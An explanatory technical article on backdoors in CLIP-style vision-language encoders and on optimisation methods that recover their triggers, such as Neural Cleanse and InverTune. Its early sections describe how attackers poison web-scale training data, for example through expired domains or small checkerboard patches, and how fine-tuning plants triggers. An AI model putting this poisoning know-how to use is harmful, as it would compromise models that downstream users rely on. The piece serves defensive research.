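# Recovering backdoor triggers from vision-language encoders by optimisation

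## What is a backdoor in a vision-language encoder?

A vision-language encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into points in the same space. A photograph of a dog should land closer to the sentence "a photo of a dog" than to "a photo of a banana". The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. People use it to search for and classify images, and as the visual part of larger models that answer questions about pictures.

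Someone who trains or alters a vision-language encoder can plant a backdoor in it. A backdoored encoder behaves normally unless an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, in which case it matches the image to a text the attacker chose. Trigger inversion means trying to recover the trigger from the finished model by searching for a change to the input that reproduces the backdoor's effect. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, dates from 2019 and assumes an image classifier with a fixed list of labels. CLIP has no such list, which is much of the reason the method is hard to adapt to it.

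### How CLIP compares images with text

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder is either a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer, and its text encoder is a Transformer. Both end in a linear projection into a shared vector space, and CLIP scales the resulting vector, called the embedding, to length one. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

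Training works on batches. A batch of N pairs allows N² combinations of an image with a text, and only N of those occur in the data. CLIP learns to raise the similarity of the N real pairs and to lower that of the other N² − N. Writing $s_{jk}$ for the similarity of image j and text k, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

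The first fraction is the probability CLIP assigns to the right caption for image j, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption j, out of all the images. Dividing by a small temperature τ turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. CLIP learns τ along with its other weights, and Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

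In this loss, the correct caption for an image is whichever text came with it in the dataset, regardless of what the image shows. A backdoor attack on the training data needs little more than this property.

Zero-shot classification reuses the same comparison. The user writes one prompt for each class, the text encoder embeds the prompts, and the image goes to the class whose prompt is most similar. The probability of class i is

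$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

For example, a picture of a dog might have similarities of 0.27, 0.23 and 0.17 with the prompts "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a banana". Dividing these by a temperature τ of 0.01 gives exponents of 27, 23 and 17, and the probabilities are about 98.2% for the dog, 1.8% for the cat and less than 0.01% for the banana. The low temperature turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability.

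The model needs no training on dogs, cats or bananas as classes, and users can change the classes by writing different prompts. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images.

### What the attacker changes

Backdoors in neural networks were studied before CLIP. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who outsources the training of an image classifier. The returned network scores well on the customer's test images but misbehaves on inputs with some secret property, which they called the backdoor trigger. In one example, a street-sign classifier classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when a yellow Post-it note was stuck to them. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%.

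An attacker who backdoors a classifier can target a label, but an encoder outputs only an embedding. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that the attacker can try to control the embedding and must then hope that a classifier built on it goes wrong in the intended way. The attacker therefore chooses a target text, which can be a word, a caption or a class prompt, and the trigger moves the image's embedding towards the embedding of that text.

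Suppose the target text in the example above is "a photo of a banana", and the trigger changes the dog picture's similarities to 0.25 for the dog, 0.22 for the cat and 0.33 for the banana. The model now gives the banana more than 99.9% of the probability. The image's similarity to "a photo of a dog" is still nearly as high as before, because the trigger only has to raise the target text's similarity above the others.

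Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without a trigger, which an attacker wants to leave unchanged. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gave an early definition of ASR as a probability and used 90% as an example of a high value. For CLIP, researchers usually measure both numbers in zero-shot classification. Some also measure them in retrieval, where the attack succeeds if a text about the target appears among the top ten results.

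An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless we know how often a clean model predicts the target class for the same images. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) reports this baseline alongside its results, and it is sometimes high. In zero-shot classification of house-number digits, an unmodified CLIP classified 53.55% of the images with the trigger as the target digit, zero. CLIP was bad at this task, with a clean accuracy of 11.73%. On German traffic signs, the baseline was 1.96% and the backdoor raised it to 99.82%, which is much stronger evidence that the attack had an effect.

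### Why training on web data is exposed

CLIP needs hundreds of millions of captioned images for training, too many to check by hand. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) calls it infeasible to curate samples at this scale. Developers use automatic filters to remove noise, such as duplicate images, but they didn't design these filters to stop an adversary.

The way such datasets are distributed also makes them easier to poison. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that a curator typically keeps only a list of links to the images. An attacker can buy an expired domain that the list still points to and choose what it serves to the next person who downloads the dataset.

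Carlini and Terzis were the first to demonstrate such a backdoor. To Conceptual Captions, a dataset of three million captioned web images, they added images with a small checkerboard patch in the corner, covering about half a percent of the image. The added images had little in common apart from the patch, but their captions all mentioned the target label. A model can lower its training loss on these pairs by associating the patch with the target label.

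With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded 50% of the time in zero-shot classification over the ImageNet classes, where chance would be around 0.1%. None of the poisoned models had a significantly lower clean accuracy. Among earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers, those that left the labels looking correct had needed to poison about 1% of the training data. Attacks have improved since these 2021 results, and Huang and colleagues describe the success rate at the same 0.01% as almost perfect. They also found that Conceptual Captions already contained an unintentional backdoor.

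Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well whether the dataset held 50,000 pairs or three million, which suggests that the absolute number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the dataset. But with 75 poisoned pairs, the attack weakened once the dataset passed a million. CLIP's dataset had 400 million pairs, far more than they tested, so these results don't show whether a few hundred poisoned pairs would be enough at that size. Larger models were easier to backdoor, at least up to the 30 million parameters they tried.

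Their measurements also show how the backdoor changes the embeddings. In the poisoned model, two random images had a similarity of about 0.1, but two that both carried the patch had a similarity of 0.78. The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes this as a change to the geometry of the representation, whereas a backdoor in a classifier may only move a decision boundary. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted the embeddings of a backdoored CLIP and found that triggered images formed their own cluster, away from the target class's images but closer to the target text than to their original text.

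### Three ways in

A backdoor can enter through the pretraining data. In this case, the attacker controls only a few image-text pairs, and the developer who trains the model is honest and unaware of the attack.

An attacker can also insert a backdoor by fine-tuning a finished encoder. According to Jia and colleagues, the attacker could be the encoder's provider or a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. Their attack, BadEncoder, changes only the image encoder. It trains the encoder to give images containing the trigger nearly the same embedding as a reference picture of the target, and to leave all other embeddings unchanged. Any classifier that a customer later builds on the encoder inherits the backdoor, even if the customer does everything properly.

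In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues also fine-tune a pretrained CLIP. They first optimise the trigger so that the model already embeds images carrying it near the target's text and real pictures of the target. Fine-tuning then needs to change the weights only slightly, which makes the backdoor harder to detect and remove.

The third way to insert a backdoor leaves both encoders unchanged. In prompt tuning, a developer replaces the fixed words "a photo of a" with learned vectors, and in one variant a small network computes these vectors separately for each image. *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) puts the backdoor in that network by training it together with a faint noise pattern that serves as the trigger. Training required only 16 images per class. Over eleven datasets, the ASR averaged 99.5% on the classes seen in training, and clean accuracy averaged 79.6%, compared with 80.5%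 for the same tuning method without a backdoor.

Two unrelated attacks are named BadCLIP, and papers on defences use that name alone for either one. From here on, BadCLIP-Dual refers to the fine-tuning attack of Liang and colleagues, named for its use of both text and image embeddings, and BadCLIP-Prompt refers to the prompt-tuning attack of Bai and colleagues.

The difference matters for inspection. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examined models with the prompt-tuned kind of backdoor and found that the image embeddings of clean and triggered pictures largely overlapped. But whenever the trigger was present, the outputs of the small network formed one tight cluster and shifted the text embeddings. The trigger in BadCLIP-Prompt therefore works mostly by changing the text embeddings. The two encoders are clean, so an inspection that checks only them will miss the backdoor.

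Most experiments on defences use the fine-tuning route because of cost, even for attacks that could in principle work through pretraining data. Singh and colleagues give this reason for poisoning pretrained models. It seems plausible that a backdoor from pretraining behaves much like one from a short round of fine-tuning, but results on fine-tuned backdoors don't establish that.

### The attacks that serve as tests

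Besides BadEncoder and the two BadCLIPs, researchers test their defences on four older attacks designed for image classifiers. These four differ mainly in what the trigger looks like.

- **BadNets** uses a small patch, after the stickers of Gu and colleagues. In tests on CLIP it is usually a square of random noise.
- **Blended**, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a pattern faintly into the whole image.
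- **SIG** adds a weak sinusoidal signal, which looks like faint stripes. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added it only to training images that already belonged to the target class, so that every label remained correct.
- **WaNet** adds nothing to the picture. As *WaNet* (2021) describes it, the trigger is a slight, smooth warping of the image that people rarely notice.

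Sun and colleagues put six of these attacks into the same CLIP model, with a ResNet-50 as image encoder and "mushroom" as the target. They used half a million pairs from Conceptual Captions and set the poisoning rate, the share of pairs that carry the trigger, to 0.3%. That is thirty times the rate that Carlini and Terzis needed. Before any defence, zero-shot classification on ImageNet gave these results:

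| Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 58.21 | 87.73 |
| Blended | 58.74 | 96.35 |
| SIG | 58.30 | 82.57 |
| WaNet | 58.64 | 96.18 |
| BadEncoder | 53.10 | 80.13 |
| BadCLIP-Dual | 58.32 | 98.36 |

Five of the six models have almost the same clean accuracy, so a user who tested them only on ordinary images could not tell them apart. The BadEncoder model is about five points less accurate, which a careful user might notice. BadEncoder lowered CLIP's accuracy less in Jia and colleagues' experiments, by at most 1.8 points on the three zero-shot tasks they tried.

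### Patterns that fool a clean model

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that classifiers trained without an attacker's interference also have patterns that make them misread most images. For each network, they could compute one very small perturbation that made the network misclassify almost any natural image to which it was added. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that perturbations with a norm of at most 4% of the image's norm fooled leading classifiers on around 80% of images or more.

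A trigger works because training tied that pattern to a particular output, whereas a universal adversarial perturbation exploits weaknesses that nobody put there. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a non-malicious model. An attacker who plants a backdoor can also choose any trigger, such as a Post-it note, but someone looking for a universal perturbation has to compute it from the model and accept the resulting pattern.

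Backdoor triggers and universal adversarial perturbations can have similar effects. A trigger sends every image to one chosen target. The original universal perturbations only had to cause some error, but one can also compute a perturbation that pushes images towards a chosen class, which is close to what trigger inversion does. Jindal and colleagues note that inversion methods which look for small, localised triggers sometimes converge to universal adversarial noise and so raise false alarms on clean models.

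In BadCLIP-Dual, Liang and colleagues optimise their trigger against the clean model, and ideally it would mislead that model before any poisoning. The finished trigger is therefore partly an adversarial pattern and partly a planted association.

### What the inspector has to work with

The inspector in this literature receives a finished model and has to decide whether it is safe to use. Jindal and colleagues imagine a customer hiring an independent security firm before deployment. The firm has the model's weights and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can come from an unrelated dataset. It doesn't have the training data, the trigger, or any image that contains the trigger. Sun and colleagues make similar assumptions but allow 50,000 clean images from ImageNet.

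An inspector who has the weights can run the model and also compute gradients, which measure how the similarity between an image and a given text would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Neural Cleanse keeps the model's weights fixed and uses such gradients to optimise a mask, which determines where to overwrite the image, and a pattern, which determines what to overwrite it with.

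Jindal and colleagues give the defender a list of possible target classes, which is reasonable for a model that a customer ordered for a particular task. Sun and colleagues assume the defender does not know the target, which is more realistic for a general-purpose CLIP from a public repository, since the backdoor's target text could be almost any phrase.

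## How does Neural Cleanse recover a trigger from an image classifier?

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a backdoor makes one class unusually easy to reach. Making an ordinary classifier label every photograph as a stop sign requires changing a large part of each photograph, but a small sticker is enough if the classifier has a backdoor that targets stop signs. For each class, the method therefore estimates the smallest change that makes the classifier assign images of all other classes to that class. A class that needs far less change than the rest is probably a backdoor's target, and the change is an estimate of the trigger.

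### A shortcut into one class

Think of the classifier as dividing the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. A trigger creates a shortcut from every region into the target's region. Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to class i, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of a trigger planted for class t. Wang and colleagues expect that

$$\delta_t \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta_i$$

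The left-hand inequality is true by definition if the trigger works on every image, because the trigger is then one of the changes that reach class t. The right-hand inequality depends on the assumptions that the attacker kept the trigger small and that no clean class is nearly as easy to reach.

Gradient descent might not find a shortcut even if one exists. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, offers a reason why it often does. The outputs of backdoored models tend to change slowly around images that carry the trigger. Presumably, a rough approximation of the trigger therefore already has some effect, and the search can then improve the approximation.

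### The search for one candidate class

Neural Cleanse applies a candidate trigger to an image x by mixing the image with a pattern:

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \text{pattern}$$

The pattern holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which applies to all three colour channels. Where the mask is 0, the image stays the same, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces the image. For example, if the mask is 0.2 at a pixel where the image has a brightness of 100 and the pattern has a brightness of 250, the new brightness is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. Zeros and ones would be enough to represent a real sticker, but the mask also allows values in between so that gradient descent can change it gradually.

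For a candidate class $y_t$, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images, where f is the classifier. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is low when the classifier gives the candidate class a high probability. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, meaning the sum of all its values, multiplied by a weight λ. An opaque square of 4 × 4 pixels has a norm of 16. So does a faint overlay that covers 160 pixels with a mask value of 0.1, which means that a low norm doesn't guarantee a compact trigger.

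The weight λ balances the two terms. If it is too low, the trigger can spread over the whole image, and if it is too high, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger sends more than 99% of the clean images to the candidate class. They report that detection is not sensitive to this threshold, but they give no schedule for adjusting λ. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a later method, gives a schedule for its own weights. It multiplies them by a fixed factor when the trigger succeeds often enough, divides them by that factor when it doesn't, and repeats until the penalties settle.

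The inspector doesn't know which class is the target, so the search must run once for each class. For a face recognition model that identifies 1,283 people, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card. For the largest models in the paper, a full scan could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues cut the scan from 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping each search early and continuing only with the 100 classes that had the smallest triggers at that point, plus 100 random classes for comparison. This shortcut could discard the true target. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) gives an example of a model whose true target still had a very large trigger after the first round. The paper's method, K-Arm, instead keeps returning to whichever class's trigger is shrinking fastest. Neither method saves enough time when the target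 could be any phrase in a language.

### Finding the outlier

The scan produces one mask norm per class. To decide whether the smallest is suspicious, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives these norms:

30, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105, 110

The median norm is 99. The distances from 99 are 69, 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 11, and their median is 4. Multiplying 4 by 1.4826 gives 5.93, which is comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median norm divided by 5.93. The index is 69 / 5.93 = 11.6 for the class with norm 30 and 11 / 5.93 = 1.9 for the class with norm 110.

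Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. The second condition excludes classes with unusually large norms, which can also have a high index but are only unusually hard to reach. Some later papers get the rule backwards. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023), for example, describes a model as backdoored when the index is below 2. This is an easy mistake because a backdoor gives a small norm but a large index.

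For normally distributed data, a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This probability applies to each class separately, not to the scan as a whole. If the norms of 1,283 clean classes followed a normal distribution, about 29 would fall that far below the median by chance. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the clean face model with 1,283 classes had no false alarms, while the backdoored version had 23.

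### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models. They planted four of the backdoors themselves with the BadNets method, using a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognition models from the Trojan Attack paper. That attack designs a trigger to strongly activate particular neurons, then retrains the model to link those neurons to the target. Its triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image.

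All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. Neural Cleanse also identified the right target class in every case, although it wrongly flagged one other class in the Trojan Square model and 23 in the YouTube Face model.

| Model | Classes | Norm of true trigger | Norm of recovered trigger | Neuron overlap | ASR before repair (%) | ASR after repair (%) |
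|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 | 99.90 | 0.57 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 | 97.40 | 0.14 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 | 97.20 | 6.70 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 | 97.03 | 6.09 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 | 99.90 | 3.70 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 | 97.60 | 0.00 |

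The recovered triggers worked at least as well as the real ones, with success rates above 97.5%, as expected from a search that optimises for success. Their resemblance to the real triggers depended on the attack. In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the real one and looked roughly like the original white square, with some pixels missing or off-colour. In the two Trojan Attack models, it appeared in a different place, looked different and was much smaller.

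The neuron overlap in the table measures how much the original and recovered triggers rely on the same neurons. Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for each trigger, and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was substantial for BadNets but only about 0.1 for the Trojan Attack. In the two Trojan Attack models, the search had found a different pattern that led to the same class.

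One repair method Wang and colleagues tried was pruning, which switches off the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. In Trojan Square, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Someone who tested the repair only with the recovered trigger would have thought it had mostly worked.

Unlearning worked better. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training data (all of it for PubFig, which is small), added the recovered trigger to a fifth of these images, kept the correct labels and trained the model for one pass. The last column of the table shows how often the attacker's trigger worked afterwards. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 points, on traffic signs.

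Neural Cleanse also reports results for the same training without any trigger in the images. The success rates of the four BadNets backdoors stayed above 93%, so repairing those models required the recovered trigger. But this training reduced Trojan Square's success rate to 10.9% and Trojan Watermark's to zero. For these two models, successful unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the recovered trigger was a good copy of the original.

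### What the method assumes

Neural Cleanse needs a fixed list of classes because it searches for a trigger for each class and compares the triggers' norms. It also needs the model's gradients and some clean images. The original experiments mostly took these images from the training set, though using half of the test set gave similar results.

The trigger also has to work on images of any class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists this as an assumption of trigger reconstruction in general. A search for a change that works on every image can miss a trigger that affects only one class. Wang and colleagues suggest running a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. This worked in a test on MNIST, but it multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

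The outlier test assumes that most classes are clean. Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for more and more classes of the traffic-sign model, and detection became very difficult beyond eight of its 43 classes. The search still recovered the right triggers, but too many had small norms for any to stand out. When several triggers target the same class, one run tends to find only one of them. For a model with nine triggers, three rounds of detection and repair reduced the success rate of each to below 5%.

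Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and sits in a limited part of the image, and this assumption has caused the most trouble. On traffic signs, detection failed once the square trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, or about 19% of the area. The limit was 39% for YouTube Face and 18% for MNIST. Wang and colleagues explain that when a model has more classes, moving images into a clean class takes a larger change, so a larger trigger can still be detected.

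In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) found much lower limits when they tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. It detected every trigger covering up to 4% of the image and none above 6%. At 6%, the detection rate was around 67% with all 50,000 training images but only 20% with one image per class.

Liu and colleagues also show that the search can fail because a natural feature of a class, such as an airplane's wing, can make the model predict that class just as a trigger does. In one model with a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane", the search recovered something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and what looked like a wing in the other 40%, depending on the random starting point. For the clean class "deer", it produced what looked like an antler. *Pick your Poison* (2023) also shows a recovered pattern with near-perfect success for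 a class that nobody had poisoned, so finding such a pattern does not by itself prove there is a backdoor.

### How later methods changed the search

TABOR keeps the mask and pattern but adds penalties against the kinds of false trigger that Guo and colleagues had seen Neural Cleanse produce. One penalises triggers that are too large, and another scattered pixels. A third blanks out the area under the trigger and checks that the model still recognises the original object, which rules out patterns that work by covering it. The last checks that the trigger leads to the target class without the rest of the picture. TABOR also replaces the mask norm in the outlier test with a score that combines the trigger's size, smoothness, success and results on these checks.

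Guo and colleagues measured how well the recovered area matched the true one with an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. For a 6 × 6 pixel white square in the bottom right corner of traffic signs, TABOR raised the score from 0.30 to 0.92. But for Firefox logos on ImageNet pictures, its score never exceeded 0.42. TABOR typically recovered a small part of the logo, which can be enough to detect a backdoor but is a poor reconstruction. Its design also assumes that triggers sit in a corner, where they don't hide the main object.

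Neural Cleanse did much worse in the same tests than in its original experiments. It often missed the backdoor and flagged a clean traffic-sign model as backdoored. Developers of rival methods ran the tests, so part of the gap may come from how they configured Neural Cleanse. But the tests also varied the trigger's size, shape and position far more than the original experiments did.

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) varies the activation of one neuron inside the network at a time, holding the others in that layer fixed, and measures how the outputs change. A neuron is suspicious if some activation level strongly raises the output for the same class on every test image. ABS then searches for an input pattern that produces this activation, and considers the model backdoored if the pattern makes it assign other images to that class. This search has a more specific goal than finding anything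 that looks like an airplane, and it doesn't require the trigger to be small.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models and reported detection rates above 90% in most settings, using one image per class. But ABS assumes instead that a single neuron is enough to raise the target class's score. They acknowledge that a more advanced attack could spread the backdoor over a group of neurons.

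Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, blame the mask itself. Neural Cleanse multiplies the mask by the pattern and has to optimise both together, which creates many local optima where the search can get stuck. It also leaves many mask values between 0 and 0.1, too small to matter individually but collectively necessary for the trigger to work. Their method, Pixel Backdoor, drops the mask and optimises two numbers per pixel, $b_p$ for making it brighter and $b_n$ for making it darker:

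$$x' = \text{clip}\left(x + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh b_p + 1)\cdot 255 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh b_n + 1)\cdot 255\right)$$

The clip function keeps the result within the valid pixel range. The tanh function is flat at both ends, so a pixel can settle at no change or at the maximum change. A penalty on the total change pushes most pixels towards no change.

In one test, Tao and colleagues searched for a pattern that makes an ImageNet classifier label sea turtles as kangaroos. The pattern found by Neural Cleanse changed 26,583 pixels and worked on 28% of new images, while the one found by Pixel Backdoor changed 822 and worked on 70%. The pixel count puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage because it minimises the sum of the mask values instead, but the difference in success rate is also large. The classifier had no planted backdoor, so better optimisation also makes it easier to find effective triggers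 in clean models.

Pixel Backdoor helped with detection. On four models backdoored with the warping attack WaNet, Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74 and so missed them all, while Pixel Backdoor gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15. Tao and colleagues think the models had learned low-level features from the warped images, such as curly lines, which a small pattern could imitate.

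Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, go further and let the search learn what kind of change the trigger is. An image filter or a warp affects each picture differently, so no fixed patch of pixels can reproduce it exactly. UNICORN first transforms the image with a function φ, applies the mask m and pattern t there, and then transforms the result back:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x) + m\cdot t\big)$$

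If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. UNICORN uses two neural networks to approximate φ and its inverse, and trains them together with the mask and pattern. This search is flexible enough to easily find changes unrelated to the backdoor, so UNICORN adds constraints. The changed image must still look like the original, and the part of the classifier's internal activity that responds to the trigger must produce the target class even when combined with the remaining activity from another image.

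On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered succeeded 92.4% of the time for a patch but only 61.9% for WaNet. UNICORN's triggers succeeded 99.6% of the time for the patch and 99.95% for WaNet. Much of UNICORN's success comes from its constraint on internal activity. Removing it lowered the average success rate on another model from 94% to about 65%.

UNICORN also worked without class scores. Wang, Mei and colleagues applied it to an image encoder with a BadEncoder backdoor, replacing the cross-entropy with the similarity between the embeddings of the changed image and a reference picture of the target. In classifiers built on the encoder, the recovered triggers succeeded 97.0% of the time on average, compared with 97.9% for the planted ones. The encoder handled only images, and the reference pictures came from the classes the attack targeted.

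## What changes when the target is a text and not a class label?

Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that raises a class score, but an encoder has no class scores. On BadEncoder, UNICORN instead used the embedding of a reference picture as the target. With CLIP, the inspector can use the embedding of the target text. We assume for now that the inspector knows this text. The right objective then depends on which other texts the target must outscore.

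### From a class score to a similarity

The inspector embeds the target text once, scales the result to length one and keeps it as a fixed vector $v_t$. Let $z(x')$ be the embedding, also of length one, of an image x' that carries the candidate trigger. The score to raise is

$$s_t(x') = z(x')\cdot v_t$$

which is the cosine similarity between the image and the text. Its gradient runs back through the image encoder to the pixels, and from there to the mask and pattern. The weights stay fixed, as before.

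If the inspector also has prompts for other classes, CLIP becomes an ordinary classifier whose score for class i is $\alpha s_i$. Here α is the logit scale, which is one divided by the temperature τ and about 100 in OpenAI's released models. With these scores, the cross-entropy in Neural Cleanse becomes

$$\ell = -\alpha s_t + \log\sum_j e^{\alpha s_j}$$

The first term rewards similarity to the target text. The second grows with the similarity to every text on the list, and at a scale of 100 it depends almost entirely on the highest similarity. Huang and colleagues maximise only the similarity to the target, Sun and colleagues keep both terms, and Jindal and colleagues replace the second with the score of the highest-scoring other text.

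### Maximising the similarity alone

Huang and colleagues use a mask m and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. With the sign that the search needs, their objective is to minimise

$$-s_t(x') + \lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}$$

over a set of images, where TV stands for total variation.

The formula in their paper has no minus sign before the similarity. Read literally, it would push images away from the target text, but the trigger they recovered pulls images towards it. The missing sign is probably a slip, unless "sim" stands for a distance. The documentation of their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, covers only a script that tests the finished trigger, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. In *SEER* (2024), Zhu, Ning and colleagues include the sign in a closely related objective, minimising one minus the cosine similarity, plus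 a penalty on the mask.

The L1 penalty on the mask matters even more here than with a classifier. Without it, the search could replace the whole image with a picture of a banana, which any CLIP model would match to "a photo of a banana", whether or not it has a backdoor.

The total-variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages scattered specks. An opaque 4 × 4 square and 16 opaque pixels that don't touch each other both have a mask L1 norm of 16. But the square has 16 pixel edges where the mask jumps between 0 and 1, while the scattered pixels have 64, so their total variation is four times as high.

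Neural Cleanse adjusts λ according to how often the trigger succeeds. With a single text and no competing texts, there is no success rate, so the inspector has to set the loss weights in advance or choose a target similarity.

### Why a high similarity can fail

Suppose a picture of a dog has similarities of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.18 with the prompts for dog, cat and banana, and the search is looking for a trigger that leads to "banana". It finds two candidates. Trigger A raises the banana's similarity to 0.26 and leaves the others alone. Trigger B raises it to only 0.24 but lowers the dog to 0.20 and the cat to 0.19. At a logit scale of 100, the results are:

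| | Dog | Cat | Banana | Probability of banana | Margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | below 0.01% | −0.10 | 10.00 |
| Trigger A | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 11.9% | −0.02 | 2.13 |
| Trigger B | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 97.6% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The margin is the banana's similarity minus the highest similarity of any other candidate. A search based on the banana's similarity alone selects trigger A, which scores 0.26 against 0.24 for trigger B. But with trigger A, the dog's similarity is still higher than the banana's, so the attack fails. Trigger B is better on both the margin and the cross-entropy, and it works.

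The table also shows why penalty weights don't carry over from one objective to another. Going from no trigger to trigger B lowers the cross-entropy by about 10 and raises the similarity by only 0.06. A mask penalty that is small compared with the change in cross-entropy could outweigh the change in similarity, and the search would then shrink the mask to nothing.

A planted trigger may produce both a high similarity to the target text and a wide margin over the other classes. Sun and colleagues measured image-text similarities for images from ten classes in a CLIP model with a BadCLIP-Dual backdoor. Images with the trigger had a similarity of about 0.23 to 0.25 with the target text and at most 0.14 with any other class. In such a model, a search for high similarity to the target text has a good chance of finding a pattern that also makes the model classify images as the target.

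Similarity alone is also the only one of these objectives that works without a list of rivals. Huang and colleagues sought a trigger for a whole caption, which has no obvious set of rival captions. Anyone reporting an attack success rate (ASR) must still choose the rivals afterwards, and the result depends on that choice. A trigger like A would fail against a list that contains "dog" but succeed against one with only "cat" and "car", if the similarity to "car" is low.

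### Comparing the target with every class prompt

InverTune, the method of Sun and colleagues, also uses a mask and pattern. It minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

$$5\,L_{\text{align}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{emb}} + L_{\text{sim}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{mask}}$$

The alignment term is

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_t(x')/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x')/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the prompts for all the classes under consideration, including the target. It has the same form as the image half of CLIP's training loss, with class prompts in place of the captions in a batch. Since the other classes appear in the denominator, the search gains by lowering their similarities as well as by raising the target's, which guards against solutions like trigger A.

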